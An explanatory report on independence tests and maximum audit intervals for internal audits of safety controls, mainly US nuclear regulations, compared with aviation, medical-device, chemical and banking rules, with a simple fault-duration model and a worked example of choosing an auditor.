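# Independence and Frequency Requirements for Internal Audit of Safety-Critical Controls

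## What internal audit of a safety control is

In an internal audit, an organization checks its own controls using people who do not run them. Most public companies have an internal audit team. In nuclear power, aviation and some other licensed industries, the law also requires internal audits of measures that protect people from accidents, and usually sets a maximum time between audits.

The emergency plan of an American nuclear power plant is an example. The plan sets out, among other things, who can order an evacuation, how the public will learn of it and where injured people will be treated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the plant's operator to have people with no direct responsibility for the program behind the plan review all of it, even though the manager who runs the program probably knows it better than anyone. Under the rule published in the Federal Register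 (1999), no part of the program may go more than 24 months without such a review. Both requirements could change. Nuclear News, in *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), reported that a presidential order had given the agency until November 23, 2026 to overhaul its rules, and one of the NRC's proposals would allow performance-based emergency planning for every type of reactor.

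The emergency plan is a *control*: a technical or procedural measure meant to prevent or limit a harm. Auditors use the word at least this broadly, but nuclear regulations use it more narrowly. The eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the online text of the reactor rules, defines "controls" as apparatus whose manipulation directly affects a reactor's reactivity or power level, which excludes evacuation plans. The same rules define a *licensee* as a person, including a corporation, with authority to conduct activities under a license from the NRC. In general, a licensee is an organization that may operate only under a regulator's license and its conditions.

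The *accountable manager* is the manager answerable for the control under audit. (European aviation law gives the same title to an operator's top executive, who is usually far more senior.) A *program element* is a part of the program that an auditor can check on its own. For example, the federal list of what an emergency plan must contain, which CustomsMobile reproduces, includes first aid and decontamination on site, treatment at outside facilities, and staff training. The reactor rule requires audits to cover every element, so auditors who checked the drills thoroughly but never opened the training records would leave the licensee in breach.

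A *finding* is a recorded failure to meet a requirement, or a weakness, that someone must correct. The NRC's guidance on judging emergency preparedness distinguishes a program that breaches a requirement from a breach during a real event that stops a program element from working. In the second case, the most likely cause is that people performed badly with a sound element, but sometimes the element itself was inadequate. Suppose an auditor discovers that a shift team warned the county too late. Retraining the team will not prevent another delay if the procedure has too many steps for any team to finish in time. If the finding records only that notification was late, the accountable manager has to guess which problem to fix.

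### Self-assessment, inspection and external audit

An auditor is rarely the only person who looks at a control. The emergency-preparedness manager checks the program as part of running it, the NRC inspects it, and an outside firm may also examine it. These checks can involve the same records and even the same questions, but they differ in who orders the work, who does it and who receives the results.

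| Check | Who commissions it | Who does it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The accountable manager | The people who run the control, or their manager | The accountable manager, and often senior management |
| Internal audit | The organization itself | People who do not run the control | Management and, in most models, the board |
| Regulator's inspection | The regulator | The regulator's inspectors | The regulator and the licensee |
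| External audit | The organization, often because a law or customer demands it | An outside body | The organization and others who rely on the opinion |

The people who run a control know its weak points. For that reason, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, counts management's own reports as valuable *assurance*, meaning evidence-based statements that raise someone's confidence that a process works. But the same people have something to lose from reporting a problem. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, describes how this distorts the information that reaches a company's board. Many directors work part-time and depend on what senior managers tell them, and a manager whose career gains from a decision may play down its risks. In his account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head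 of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

Schuett also notes that "internal audit" has two meanings. It can mean a specific team, independent of senior management, that assesses risk management continuously and reports to the board. It can also mean any audit that members of the organization do themselves, perhaps only once or for the legal department. He uses the first, narrower sense. Safety rules tend to need a broader one. For example, the NRC's requirement concerns who reviews the program, and a licensee can meet it without creating an audit department.

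People outside a company can carry out its internal audit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that a company may outsource some or all of the work. A consultant whom the licensee hires to review its emergency program, and who reports only to the licensee, is doing an internal audit in the sense used here, although the second of Schuett's meanings would exclude it. An external auditor gives an opinion that others will also rely on, which has a different sort of credibility, but external auditors usually have less access. Schuett observes that external audits are typically snapshots and that companies may hesitate to show outsiders sensitive work. He concludes that a company should want both internal and external audits.

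Inspection also differs from internal audit because the licensee controls neither its timing nor its scope. That scope can be limited. NRC's *Attachment 82002.04* (2011), a procedure for inspecting emergency preparedness, confines the evaluation to the licensee's staff, activities, records and facilities, even though an emergency plan depends heavily on outside police, hospitals and local officials. The amount of inspection can also fall for reasons unconnected with any one plant. According to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, the agency's staff have recommended changes that, together with others already approved, would cut annualized inspection hours from 2,018 to 1,245. A licensee that relied on inspectors as its auditors would lose more than a third of its checking through a decision it did not make.

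### The Three Lines Model

The IIA's Three Lines Model is usually used to describe who checks whom inside an organization. The first line runs the operation and manages its risks. The second line is made up of specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and quality, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line. It examines the work of the other two and reports to management and the board. At a nuclear plant, the emergency-preparedness manager would be in the first line, a compliance group that tracks drill results across the company's plants would be in the second, and the auditors would be in the third.

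The three lines model came out of finance. *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an article by the risk-management software vendor Protecht, traces it to a 2003 paper in which the British financial regulator noted that many firms already spoke of "three lines of defence". The IIA popularized a version in 2013 and dropped "defense" from the name in 2020. On July 8, 2026, the IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a new statement that keeps the core structure (Mims, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, 2026).

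For safety audits, the most important boundary is between the second and third lines. The 2020 paper describes second-line specialists as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines", because their advice and monitoring feed into management's decisions. This is so even though they have their own manager, criticize the first line, and sometimes report directly to the board. For example, a compliance group that helped to write the plant's training schedule has a stake in that schedule. IIA-Australia (2026) also places the first two lines inside the management structure and the third outside it.

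Several arrangements are meant to keep auditors independent. Under the IIA's model, the board oversees the hiring and firing of the head of audit, approves the audit plan and budget, and meets the head of audit without managers present. Auditors make no management decisions and give no assurance on activities they are, or recently were, responsible for. If the head of audit has taken responsibility for an activity, the IIA wants a qualified third party to audit it. The IIA's model is stricter than the reactor rule, so a second-line reviewer might satisfy the NRC but not the IIA.

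The best recent evidence of how closely organizations follow the model is the Internal Audit Foundation's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, a report on a survey of more than 3,000 audit and risk professionals in late 2025. In the survey, 72% of respondents said their organization used the model to separate the second line from the third, but 32% said their head of audit oversaw or held at least some second-line duties. Among those heads of audit, 57% had a role in enterprise risk management (the organization-wide process for identifying and handling risks), 43% in internal control and 39% in compliance. Many organizations that say they use the model are therefore probably blurring the boundary it is meant to maintain.

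It is less clear whether the blurring does harm. Only 20% of respondents believed that duties shared between the two lines might threaten the independence of audit in their own organization, and the report concludes from this that the threat is limited in practice. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a briefing for boards, also cites the figure as reassurance. But the respondents were auditors and risk managers assessing their own arrangements, and their answers may be biased because some of the 80% who saw no threat would have to give up part of their job if they saw one.

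The free-text answers are more useful for setting up a safety audit. Respondents who did see a threat described auditors who took over risk management from managers, who designed or put in place controls they would later examine, or who gradually took on continuous monitoring because nobody else was doing it. In each case the auditor risks *self-review*, which means auditing work they designed, approved or carried out themselves. Some respondents also described managers who relax because "audit will catch it".

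Too much independence also causes problems, because auditors who keep too far away from the operation do not understand it and duplicate work. In the same survey, 28% named better coverage of risks as the main benefit of coordination between the two lines and 26% named less duplication, while 24% said that the independence of audit had limited communication across the organization. The IIA says that independence does not mean isolation, and its 2026 statement accepts second-line duties for a head of audit if appropriate safeguards are in place. Protecht's article doubts that safeguards settle every practical concern about self-review, and sees a risk that auditors are taking on other people's responsibilities. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an association of corporate secretaries and other governance professionals, urged the IIA during the drafting not to let overlapping duties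 become the expected structure. It also noted that heads of audit commonly report to a board committee on substance but to a senior manager for administration. The model permits this, though it can give a manager influence over the auditor's working life.

The line between running a control and overseeing it is no clearer. Bankers interviewed for *The three lines of defence*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, often complained that the simplest form of the model does not separate the first two lines enough. The IIA allows one person to hold both roles. FMSB's *3 Lines Model* (2023), a review from a standards body for financial markets, recommends using the model to examine a firm's arrangements rather than treating it as a thing in itself, which seems right. An organization chart showing three lines is weak evidence that an audit is independent. Someone judging an audit's independence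 should ask what other work the auditors did last year and for whom they did it.

### Why a rule needs both independence and a time limit

A rule that required only independence or only frequent audits would cost less, but the main argument against such a rule is that faults could go uncorrected for longer.

Suppose that auditors check a program element every *T* months, and that each audit has a chance *d* of catching and reporting a fault that is present. If the fault begins at a random moment, the next audit comes *T*/2 months later on average. Every audit that misses it adds another *T* months, and the expected number of misses is 1/*d* − 1. The fault therefore lasts, on average,

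*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2) months.

If an independent auditor catches nine faults in ten and audits every 24 months, a fault lasts about 15 months. If nobody sets a limit on the interval and the same auditor comes every five years, it lasts about 37 months. If a reviewer who has reason to find nothing reports only one fault in ten, a fault lasts more than 28 months even with a review every three months. That is nearly twice as long as under the independent auditor who came an eighth as often. The percentages are invented for illustration, but the pattern does not depend on them. As the detection rate *d* approaches zero, no audit interval is short enough to make up for it.

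The formula probably overestimates how likely a biased reviewer is to catch a fault. It treats each review as a fresh chance to catch it, but someone who had a reason to overlook lapsed training in March will have the same reason in June. Repeating a review therefore helps much more when a fault was missed by chance than when it was missed because of a conflict of interest. An auditor's independence does not reduce the delay between reviews. An auditor with no stake in the emergency program can report accurately on its state in January and not know that staff cuts severely weakened it in February.

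Time limits also keep people whom an audit might embarrass from putting it off indefinitely. Without a limit, an accountable manager can always find a sensible reason to postpone, such as a refueling outage, a reorganization, or a new plan that is nearly ready, and the audit may never happen even if every reason is honest.

### What internal audit cannot do

Auditors report on controls and do not operate them. An auditor who finds that half of the emergency staff have let their training lapse records this and tells the people who can act on it, but the accountable manager is responsible for getting the staff trained. If the auditor reorganizes the training program, they will be reviewing their own work at the next audit, and the organization will have lost an independent check. This applies even in a small organization, where keeping the auditor out of the repair work can seem like a waste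 of a capable person.

For the same reason, auditors do not approve decisions such as restarting a reactor or, at an AI developer, releasing a model. An auditor can check whether the approvers had the evidence the procedure requires and whether anyone overrode an objection. If the auditor's signature is part of the approval, nobody inside the organization is left to check this.

Internal audit does not replace the regulator either. Internal auditors work for the licensee and depend on it to give them the access it promised. They cannot impose a fine or suspend a license. Schuett, who wants AI developers to adopt internal audit, calls it one additional "layer of defense" and concedes that it depends on auditors who are able and willing to identify ineffective practices. If the board does not act on a finding, an internal auditor can raise it again, but only the regulator can compel the licensee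 to act.

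## Who counts as independent of the accountable manager

American nuclear law has no single definition of an independent auditor. The NRC wrote its audit requirements at different times for different programs, and the wording varies enough that someone who qualifies to review a plant's emergency plan might not qualify to review its physical security. Standards in aviation, medical devices and banking also differ. Most of these texts cover the auditor's current job, but fewer cover past jobs or who controls the auditor's pay.

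### What the US nuclear rules exclude

Emergency plans have the loosest test of independence. Paragraph 50.54(t) of the reactor rules requires reviewers to have "no direct responsibility for the implementation" of the program (eCFR). The same paragraph makes the licensee responsible for developing, revising, implementing and maintaining the program, but the test for reviewers covers only implementation. Read literally, the test would allow a planner to review an evacuation procedure she wrote, as long as somebody else carries it out. It would also allow a review by an analyst who works for the emergency-preparedness manager but doesn't implement any part of the program.

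An analyst in the same position in the security department would not qualify to review physical security, meaning the guards, barriers and access controls that protect a reactor against sabotage. Paragraph 73.55(m) of eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* requires reviewers to be independent of the people responsible for managing the program and of anyone directly responsible for implementing it. Unlike the emergency-plan test, which concerns the reviewer's own duties, this test concerns the reviewer's relationship to other people. An analyst who reports to the security manager is not independent of her, regardless of the analyst's duties. The paragraph does not define "independent", so the licensee has to judge whether a shared boss, a former job or a valuable contract is too close a tie.

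The NRC uses almost the same test for fitness-for-duty programs, which cover drug and alcohol testing and staff fatigue. eCFR's *Audits and corrective action* requires auditors to be competent in the subject and independent of both the program's management and the people directly responsible for implementing it.

A fourth test comes from the quality-assurance criteria for nuclear plants, which apply to equipment that prevents or limits accidents and to work that affects that equipment. Criterion XVIII, in CustomsMobile's unofficial copy, *Appendix B to Part 50*, requires trained auditors "not having direct responsibilities in the areas being audited". This wording covers more kinds of responsibility than the emergency-plan test, because a planner who writes procedures is directly responsible for them even if she never carries one out. In another respect it excludes fewer people, because a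 welding supervisor could audit purchasing even if both activities belonged to one department under one manager.

Criterion I requires people who do quality assurance to report to a level of management that gives them enough authority and freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Suppose a quality auditor reports to the manager of a refueling outage, whose target is to restart the reactor on time. The auditor has no direct responsibility for the pumps she audits, so she satisfies Criterion XVIII, but her reporting line almost certainly breaches Criterion I. The NRC lets the licensee choose its own organizational structure, provided that whoever is responsible for carrying out any part of the quality program has direct access to the managers they need.

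Appendix B requires less independence for checks that are not audits. An inspector only has to be someone other than the person who did the work, and a design verifier someone other than the original designer. The verifier and designer may belong to the same organization, so a colleague in the design department could check a calculation but might not qualify to audit the department. For spent-fuel storage, the NRC uses nearly identical cost-and-schedule wording, according to eCFR, and repeats the test for auditors in *Audits*.

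| Test | Whom it excludes | Whom it lets in, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan, 50.54(t) | People directly responsible for implementing the program | The plan's author, and the manager's staff who implement nothing |
| Physical security, 73.55(m) | The program's managers and implementers, and anyone not independent of them | A former manager, or the author of a procedure, if no current tie compromises them |
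| Fitness for duty, 26.41(e) | The same people, and anyone not competent in the subject | The same people, if competent |
| Quality audits, Appendix B, Criterion XVIII | People with direct responsibilities in the audited area, and untrained auditors | A colleague from the same department who has a different area |
| Quality assurance, Appendix B, Criterion I | Staff whose reporting line exposes them to cost or schedule pressure | Anyone who reports high enough, whatever their previous job |

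These texts were in force in summer 2026, but several may change. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal open for comment until July 27, would replace prescriptive physical-security rules with performance-based ones. Another proposal, on reactor licensing, covers emergency preparedness and quality assurance, according to Power Magazine.

The best guide to what the NRC might keep is the set of rules it had already finished in March for a new licensing framework open to many reactor designs. In eCFR's *Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), the independence test for security reviewers is the same as in 73.55(m), and the NRC applies it to cybersecurity reviews as well. Self-assessments are a separate duty, so a licensee cannot count one as the independent review. The NRC dropped the fixed time limit and the requirement to send the report to named levels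 of management. A licensee now only has to document the results and keep them available for inspection, so the rules don't guarantee that anyone senior to the auditor will read them.

### Tests outside US nuclear law

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its 2016 safety requirements on leadership and management, excludes more people than the NRC does. Independent assessors may not assess areas for which their own line management is responsible. Two department heads who report to the same site director therefore could not audit each other, although 50.54(t) would allow it. The IAEA's test needs a stopping point, since the chief executive is in everyone's line management. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects each licensee to keep a permanent capability for internal challenge, often called internal regulation, which sits outside the operating line and can take concerns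 to the board.

European aviation law requires an airline to monitor its own compliance and report the findings to the accountable manager, who under that law is the top executive. Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), auditors should not be responsible for the function, procedure or product they check, which is close to Criterion XVIII. EASA also expects the head of compliance monitoring not to be one of the managers who run flight operations, training or ground operations.

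Until February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required medical-device makers to use auditors who had no direct responsibility for the matters under audit. Its rules now incorporate ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, which bars auditors from auditing their own work and requires companies to choose them in a way that ensures objectivity and impartiality. An engineer who designed a sterilization process and then moved to another team could probably have audited it under the old rule, because she was no longer responsible for it. The new rule prevents her from auditing it because the design is her own work.

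Banking supervisors have paid more attention to auditors' pay and previous jobs. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's 2012 guidance on internal audit advises against linking auditors' pay to the financial results of the business lines they audit. It also says that people who join audit from elsewhere in the bank should not audit their former activities for a sufficiently long time, without specifying how long. The IIA's 2024 Global Internal Audit Standards presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired for any activity the auditor was responsible for in the previous 12 months.

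### The components of independence

The legal tests mostly determine who may carry out an audit. An auditor's ability to find problems and report them to someone senior depends on several other arrangements, and a licensee can comply with the NRC's wording while neglecting most of them.

The most obvious danger is that auditors will review their own work, and the NRC's rules leave room for this. Criterion I of Appendix B gives quality-assurance staff the freedom to "initiate, recommend, or provide solutions" to the problems they identify. Read literally, the criteria would let an auditor design a procedure for counting keys and later audit it, because she was never directly responsible for the keys. The simplest protection is a record of what each auditor has written or approved, which the audit manager checks before assigning work.

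An auditor's independence depends both on who receives the audit report and on who the auditor works for, and these may be different people. Under 73.55(m), the report must go to the plant manager and to corporate management at least one level above whoever is responsible for day-to-day operations. The report on an emergency-plan review goes to corporate and plant management, and the report on a fitness-for-duty audit goes to senior managers at both levels. These provisions send findings to managers above the security manager, but they would not protect a reviewer who goes back to working for the plant manager after the audit. Among the NRC texts compared here, only Criterion I deals with the auditor's own position.

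Even Criterion I has no mechanism for keeping cost and schedule from influencing the auditor. The NRC passages don't cover the audit budget, the auditor's pay or who can dismiss the auditor. Suppose everyone at a plant, including the quality department, receives a bonus if a refueling outage ends on time. An auditor who discovers on the last day that half of the emergency pumps have no valid test record would cost herself and her colleagues money by reporting it. A licensee that wants to exceed the legal minimum could exclude auditors from that bonus and give control over their budget and dismissal to the board, as in the IIA's model, or to a corporate executive outside operations. This costs little, though directors would have to take an interest in a fairly junior part of the company.

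Access to records is harder to arrange in security than in most subjects because the licensee must also protect its security plans from disclosure. The NRC has an explicit right to inspect and copy the records its rules require, but paragraph 73.55(m) gives the licensee's own reviewers no such right. The fitness-for-duty rules are stronger, at least for outside contractors and drug-testing laboratories, whose contracts must reserve the licensee's right to audit them at any time, including unannounced, and to take away copies of relevant documents. The licensee can write similar terms into the charter of its own audit team. Without them, a security manager can refuse a request by saying that the auditor has no need to know.

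A manager who cannot stop the auditor from finding a problem may still try to keep it out of the report. Under 73.55(m), the report must contain the reviewers' results and recommendations as well as management's findings on how effective the program is. A security manager's disagreement with the reviewers therefore belongs alongside their results, not in place of them. But 73.55(m) does not forbid her to edit a draft, and Criterion XVIII requires managers of the audited area to review the results, which some may take as permission to approve them. It is safer for the auditor to issue the report directly, with the manager's written objection attached.

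Very few people outside the company will see the report. The licensee must keep security reviews available to NRC inspectors for three years. The emergency-plan rule is a partial exception, because state and local governments must be able to see the part of the review that assesses how well the plant works with them. Their officials are the best placed to notice if the licensee has softened that part.

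The last component is a *cooling-off period*, a minimum time between running a control and auditing it. The NRC tests don't include one. They cover only a person's current duties and relationships, so read literally, a manager who changes jobs on Friday has no direct responsibility for the program by Monday. The IIA's 12-month period is a compromise and wasn't derived from measurements, but it fits access controls reasonably well because the NRC requires licensees to account for all keys, cards and similar devices at least annually. After a year, the manager's successor should have done at least one full count.

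A 12-month cooling-off period is less convincing for the design of a control. The person with overall responsibility for the security program has to approve its procedures in writing, and a procedure can stay in force for many years after that person leaves. If it turns out to be bad, the former manager will be just as embarrassed in the third year as in the first. A better rule would combine the two approaches by keeping former managers off the audit for 12 months, then barring them from auditing anything they designed or approved that is still in use. The same caution should apply to an auditor who hopes to join the security department next year, because a cooling-off period only covers past roles.

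### Independence against competence

All these exclusions remove people who know the control well, often because they built it. The NRC dealt with this problem when a commenter on a proposed rule asked how independent reviewers had to be and what qualifications they needed. The agency kept the rule's wording on this point but explained in *Frequency of Reviews and Audits for Emergency Preparedness Programs, Safeguards Contingency Plans* (1999) that it expected reviewers to be technically competent in the subject and independent of the program, with no conflict of interest. Reviewers did not have to belong to the quality-assurance department, although that department could perform, lead or assist with the review if the licensee wished.

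The statement allows a licensee to use a security specialist from elsewhere instead of a quality auditor who knows little about security. It also offers a way to resolve cases that the wording of 50.54(t) gets wrong, such as a planner who reviews her own procedure and so has a conflict of interest. However, it is an explanation that accompanied the rule, not part of the regulation, and it referred in part to a security section that the NRC has since rewritten. It is good guidance on what the agency meant, but a licensee should not expect it to override the current text.

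Competence and independence both affect the chance *d* that an audit catches and reports a fault, which determined how long faults last in the earlier calculation. An auditor has to notice the fault and then has to report it, so

*d* = (chance of noticing) × (chance of reporting what was noticed).

In a hypothetical audit of a badge system, the engineer who built it notices nine in ten faults but reports only three in ten of those, because the rest reflect badly on her, so her *d* is 0.27. A generalist auditor notices four in ten and reports 95% of those, for a *d* of 0.38. With an audit every 24 months, the average fault would last about 77 months under the engineer and 51 under the generalist. If the generalist worked with a specialist from elsewhere, and together they noticed eight in ten faults and reported nine in ten of those, their *d* would be 0.72 and the average fault would last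 about 21 months.

These numbers are invented, and with others the engineer would beat the generalist, but they illustrate that a serious weakness in either factor ruins the audit. As before, the formula also overstates the weaker auditors' performance, because they would probably miss the same faults next time.

A generalist auditor can compare the list of people who hold vital-area badges with the list of people authorized to enter. This is worth doing because the NRC requires the licensee to control entry by such lists. But suppose that when the site cancels a badge, the main gate rejects it at once while the inner doors accept it until their software updates overnight. Both lists would be correct, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Only someone who knows how the readers communicate would think to cancel a test badge and try an inner door five minutes later.

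One remedy is to borrow a specialist from another department of the same plant, such as an instrument engineer who understands badge readers but has never worked on these ones. This is the cheapest option, and the engineer can start quickly. However, the other department loses a skilled person for the length of the audit, and the engineer may have a conflict of interest if they need the security manager's cooperation on a project next month. The audit leader can reduce this conflict by taking responsibility for the findings and how they are reported, while the engineer supplies the technical facts.

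Bringing in an auditor from another site removes more of the personal pressure. The visitor runs similar controls, has no colleagues to protect and will leave when the audit ends. The company pays for travel and for cover at the visitor's own plant. The host must also either approve the visitor for unescorted access, which the NRC restricts to people who need it for their duties, or provide an escort. If the audit covers the security department, the escort should come from another department, because the escort will hear every interview. Less obviously, visitors have a reason to be lenient if the plants audit each other in turn, and they may not notice flaws in a corporate procedure that both plants use.

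*Co-sourcing* means that an outside firm supplies some of the auditors while the licensee's own auditor leads the work. The firm can provide skills that no plant in the company has, such as testing whether an intruder could clone a badge, but the licensee must pay fees, negotiate access to protected information and teach outsiders how the site works. Because the firm may also want to sell the security manager something later, someone outside her department should select and pay the firm, and the contract could bar it from designing or repairing what it audited. The licensee remains responsible for the work it delegates. Appendix B states this rule for quality assurance, where an operator may delegate tasks to contractors or consultants but remains responsible for the program.

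Companies can also share the cost of audits. Licensees may jointly audit the contractors and drug-testing laboratories that serve their fitness-for-duty programs, or accept an audit that another licensee carried out. Each must still identify any services it relies on that the shared audit did not cover, and have them audited. Sharing makes a good specialist affordable, but one careless audit can mislead every company that accepts it. The NRC has proposed ending licensees' annual audits of federally certified laboratories altogether.

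Travel and fees for even one outside specialist would add noticeably to the cost of an ordinary review. In 1999 the NRC estimated from licensees' figures that an annual review of an emergency or security program cost about $15,000, though prices have risen since. It makes sense to use outside specialists for the parts of the control that a generalist would not understand, and to have the site's own quality auditor check the rest.

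### Six candidates for one audit

Suppose a nuclear plant needs someone to audit its access controls. The audit will cover identity checks at the gate, searches, badges, keys and the lists of people who may enter vital areas. The security manager is the accountable manager and reports to the site vice president, who also answers for the plant's output. Six people are available:

- The deputy security manager supervises the gate staff and runs the department when her boss is away.
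- The former security manager left the post eight months ago and now plans refueling outages, reporting to the outage manager.
- A quality auditor reports to the company's head office and has never worked in security.
- The safety director runs a different department but also reports to the site vice president.
- A peer supervises access control at a sister plant. Her boss is the security manager there, and no corporate security director oversees both plants.
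- A consultant wrote the current badge and key procedure six months ago. The site's security manager hired him, approved the procedure and decides whether he gets more work.

Only 73.55(m) legally governs this audit. The other columns show the result of applying the other tests' wording to the same facts.

| Candidate | 50.54(t) | 73.55(m) | Appendix B | IAEA | ISO 13485 | IIA 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
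| Deputy security manager | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Former security manager | Passes | Doubtful | Passes XVIII, fails I | Passes | Fails | Fails until month 12 |
| Quality auditor | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Depends on her department |
| Safety director | Passes | Doubtful | Passes XVIII, fails I | Fails | Mostly passes | Fails as leader |
| Sister-plant peer | Passes | Passes | Passes, if the audit leader directs her | Passes | Passes | Passes as a guest auditor |
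| Consultant | Passes | Doubtful | Passes XVIII, fails I if the security manager pays | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The deputy is the easy case. She manages the program and carries it out, and every test excludes her.

The former manager no longer has any responsibility for the controls, so he qualifies as independent under 50.54(t) and Criterion XVIII. Whether he qualifies under 73.55(m) depends on how broadly the licensee reads "independent". He does not work for the current security manager, but he approved some of the procedures and chose many of the people who carry them out. His new job also ties him to the outage schedule. The IIA's presumption against him ends in four months, but ISO 13485 would still exclude him from reviewing the procedures he approved.

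The safety director may not be independent, even though neither he nor the security manager supervises the other. If the site vice president sets the security budget and priorities, he is arguably one of the people responsible for managing the program, and he also decides the safety director's pay. The IAEA's test excludes this arrangement outright. The safety director would also have a smaller conflict if his department helped write the access system's arrangements for letting people in and out rapidly during an emergency, because he would be reviewing part of his own work.

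The consultant satisfies the literal wording of 50.54(t) and Criterion XVIII, because he implements nothing and has no continuing responsibility in the area, but he is a poor choice. He would be reviewing his own work, so he is the person least likely to conclude that the procedure is badly designed, and he depends on the security manager for his next contract. That dependence probably disqualifies him under 73.55(m), and the NRC's 1999 expectation of no conflict of interest also counts against him. If head office hired him instead, he would no longer depend on the security manager, but he would still be reviewing his own work, which nothing in 73.55(m) clearly prohibits.

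That leaves the quality auditor and the peer. The quality auditor is independent under every NRC test, though the IIA might place her department in the second line if it also advises managers on how to run their controls. However, she would probably not think of the canceled badge and the inner door. The peer would, but she may have little practice writing findings, and she might hesitate to criticize a weakness she knows her own plant shares.

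The quality auditor should lead, with the peer as her specialist, and they should send their report to the plant manager and the corporate level above. They should also interview the three people excluded as auditors. The former manager can explain why the site stopped using an older key system, the consultant can explain what he intended, and the deputy can demonstrate how the gate works at shift change. None of the three should choose the samples, judge the evidence or edit the report. The audit file should record why the licensee chose each auditor, what that person had written or approved at the site, and who decides their pay, so that an inspector can check the choice without relying on job titles.

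## Setting the longest allowed time between audits

Auditors at a nuclear plant must review each element of the physical security program within 24 months of its last review. The limit is about a year for a hospital with a strong radioactive source and three years for a chemical plant, while a European airline has to work out its own schedule. Regulators rarely explain these limits in detail, but simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of what a shorter interval can achieve.

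### Intervals by industry

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates plants that handle dangerous chemicals to protect their workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates them to protect the people who live nearby. Offshore oil and gas operators must have a safety and environmental management system (SEMS). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates hospitals, laboratories and companies that keep risky amounts of radioactive material. The security rules for these organizations are in Part 37 of the NRC's regulations, which CustomsMobile's *Security program* and FindLaw's *Access authorization program review* reproduce in part.

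| Rule | What the audit covers | Longest interval | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor emergency preparedness, 10 CFR 50.54(t) | Every program element | 12 months, or 24 if the licensee also reviews after changes and weak performance | Previous review of the element |
| Reactor physical security, 10 CFR 73.55(m) | Every program element, including cybersecurity | 24 months, but 12 for a new program or after a risky change | Previous review, start-up or change |
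| Reactor access authorization, 10 CFR 73.56(n) | The vetting of people who may enter unescorted | 24 months, or 12 for contractors' programs | Previous audit |
| Radioactive materials, 10 CFR 37.33 and 37.55 | Access authorization and security programs | "At least annually" | Not stated |
| Chemical process safety (OSHA), 29 CFR 1910.119(o) | Compliance with the process-safety standard | 3 years | Not stated, but the employer must certify each audit |
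| Chemical accident prevention (EPA), 40 CFR 68.58 and 68.79 | Compliance with the accident-prevention rules | 3 years | Not stated, but the operator must certify each audit |
| Offshore drilling (SEMS), 30 CFR 250.1920 | Every element of the management system | 2 years for the first audit, then 3 | Start of the program, then start of the previous audit |
| European airlines, Regulation 965/2012 | Compliance with the operating rules | No fixed number | The airline's own schedule |
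| Banks, Basel Committee guidance (2012) | Every activity of the bank | No fixed number | The bank's audit plan, updated at least annually |

Several of the nuclear rows may change. In June 2026 the NRC proposed lengthening the intervals for access authorization to 36 months for licensees and 24 for contractors, and ending the fixed limit for physical security. Another proposal covers emergency preparedness, and the agency's chairman hoped to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of the year, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Probably neither proposal had taken effect by early October, since FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported then that the agency was calling a different rule its first major change to reactor regulations under the presidential order.

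The chemical and offshore intervals are older and have changed less. OSHA has required an audit at least every three years since 1992, and the EPA adopted the same interval a few years later. The EPA's 2024 amendments kept the three-year interval but required outside auditors after certain accidents. The agency announced in 2025 that it would reconsider those amendments, so a plant should check the current text before planning an audit.

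For airlines and banks, the longest allowed time between audits comes mostly from supervisors' expectations. A European aviation authority normally completes its own round of oversight within 24 months, which gives an airline a practical reason to audit everything at least that often. EASA has traditionally been more specific in its guidance for aircraft maintenance companies, asking them to check every aspect of compliance every 12 months. In banking, the US Federal Reserve's 2013 guidance for larger institutions recommended auditing high-risk areas at least every 12 to 18 months and described a three- or four-year cycle as common practice for the bank as a whole.

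Interval length alone is a poor basis for ranking these industries, because their rules on who may do the audit also differ. Chemical plants and offshore platforms must both be audited at least every three years, but the offshore rule requires an accredited outside auditor, while OSHA's rule for chemical plants requires only that someone on the audit team know the process. Part 37 sets a shorter interval than the reactor rules but has no independence requirement. A hospital's security manager could therefore comply by reviewing her own program every year, although that would be a self-assessment, not an internal audit.

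### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose one plant's own security staff review it every year and catch and report six in ten faults, while another plant has an independent audit every 24 months that catches nine in ten. Most people would probably guess that one of these arrangements is clearly better.

The earlier calculation put the average life of a fault at *T* × (1/*d* − 1/2) months, where *T* is the interval and *d* the chance that an audit catches and reports the fault. To compare the two plants, it helps to separate the waiting from the missing. The chance that exactly *k* audits miss the fault before one succeeds is (1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *d*, so the average number of misses is (1 − *d*)/*d*, and the same total can be written as

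*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *d*)/*d* months.

The first term is the wait for the next audit, and the second is the time that misses add.

For the yearly review, *T* is 12 and *d* is 0.6. The average fault lasts 14 months, with 6 months of waiting for the next review and 8 more because reviews miss it. For the independent audit, *T* is 24 and *d* is 0.9. The average fault lasts 14.7 months, with 12 months of waiting and 2.7 more because of misses. The two averages are almost equal. The detection rates are invented, and the formula is an illustration that does not appear in any of the rules above.

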